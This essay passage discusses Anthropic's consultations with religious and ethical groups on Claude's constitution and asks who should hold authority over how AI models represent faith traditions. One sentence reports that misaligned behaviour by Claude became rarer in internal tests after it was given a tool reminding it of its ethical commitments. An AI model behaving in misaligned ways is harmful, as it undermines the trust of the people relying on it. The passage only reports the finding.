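By May, Anthropic had spoken to scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company hopes these conversations "might inform" the constitution, Claude's training and the behaviour it tests. The company mentions no vote, no veto and no duty to explain why it rejects advice. Participants have had some influence. After one session on how people form their characters, Anthropic gave Claude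 a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments, and misaligned behaviour became markedly rarer in several internal tests. That experiment concerned Claude's conduct, and the company says it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview.

Green thinks the company is sincere, but he also recalls participants wondering "what do we do with this information now that we have it". Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it is useful to ask whether executives mean what they say, and would rather judge their actions in light of their commercial incentives. Her test is better here because a sincere company can still ignore everyone it consults, but it is hard for outsiders to apply when the discussions are private. *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons* (Pho, 2026) describes clergy going into a reception room at the University of San Francisco to talk about AI in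 secret.

One consultant, however well chosen, can't speak for a divided tradition. Ramesh (2026) reports on one consultation in *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics*, but Hindu schools disagree even about whether the soul is identical with God. An anthropologist in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) warns that this use of religion can favor some traditions and distort others.

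The universities in CEFE-AI, the consortium behind the AllFaith benchmark, chose themselves and have no say over any company's model. But they decide what their tests measure, and a company that wants a good score has to take those choices into account. Their choices carry less authority among believers. A Baptist university can't define doctrine for Baptists, and no Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist institution belongs to the consortium.

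Companies could share some power without giving up control of the whole constitution. They could publish the advice they received and their reasons for rejecting any of it, and let each tradition's own bodies correct the model's account of what that tradition teaches. A company would know whom to ask about Catholic teaching, but for Baptists it would have to ask many congregations and publish more than one answer.
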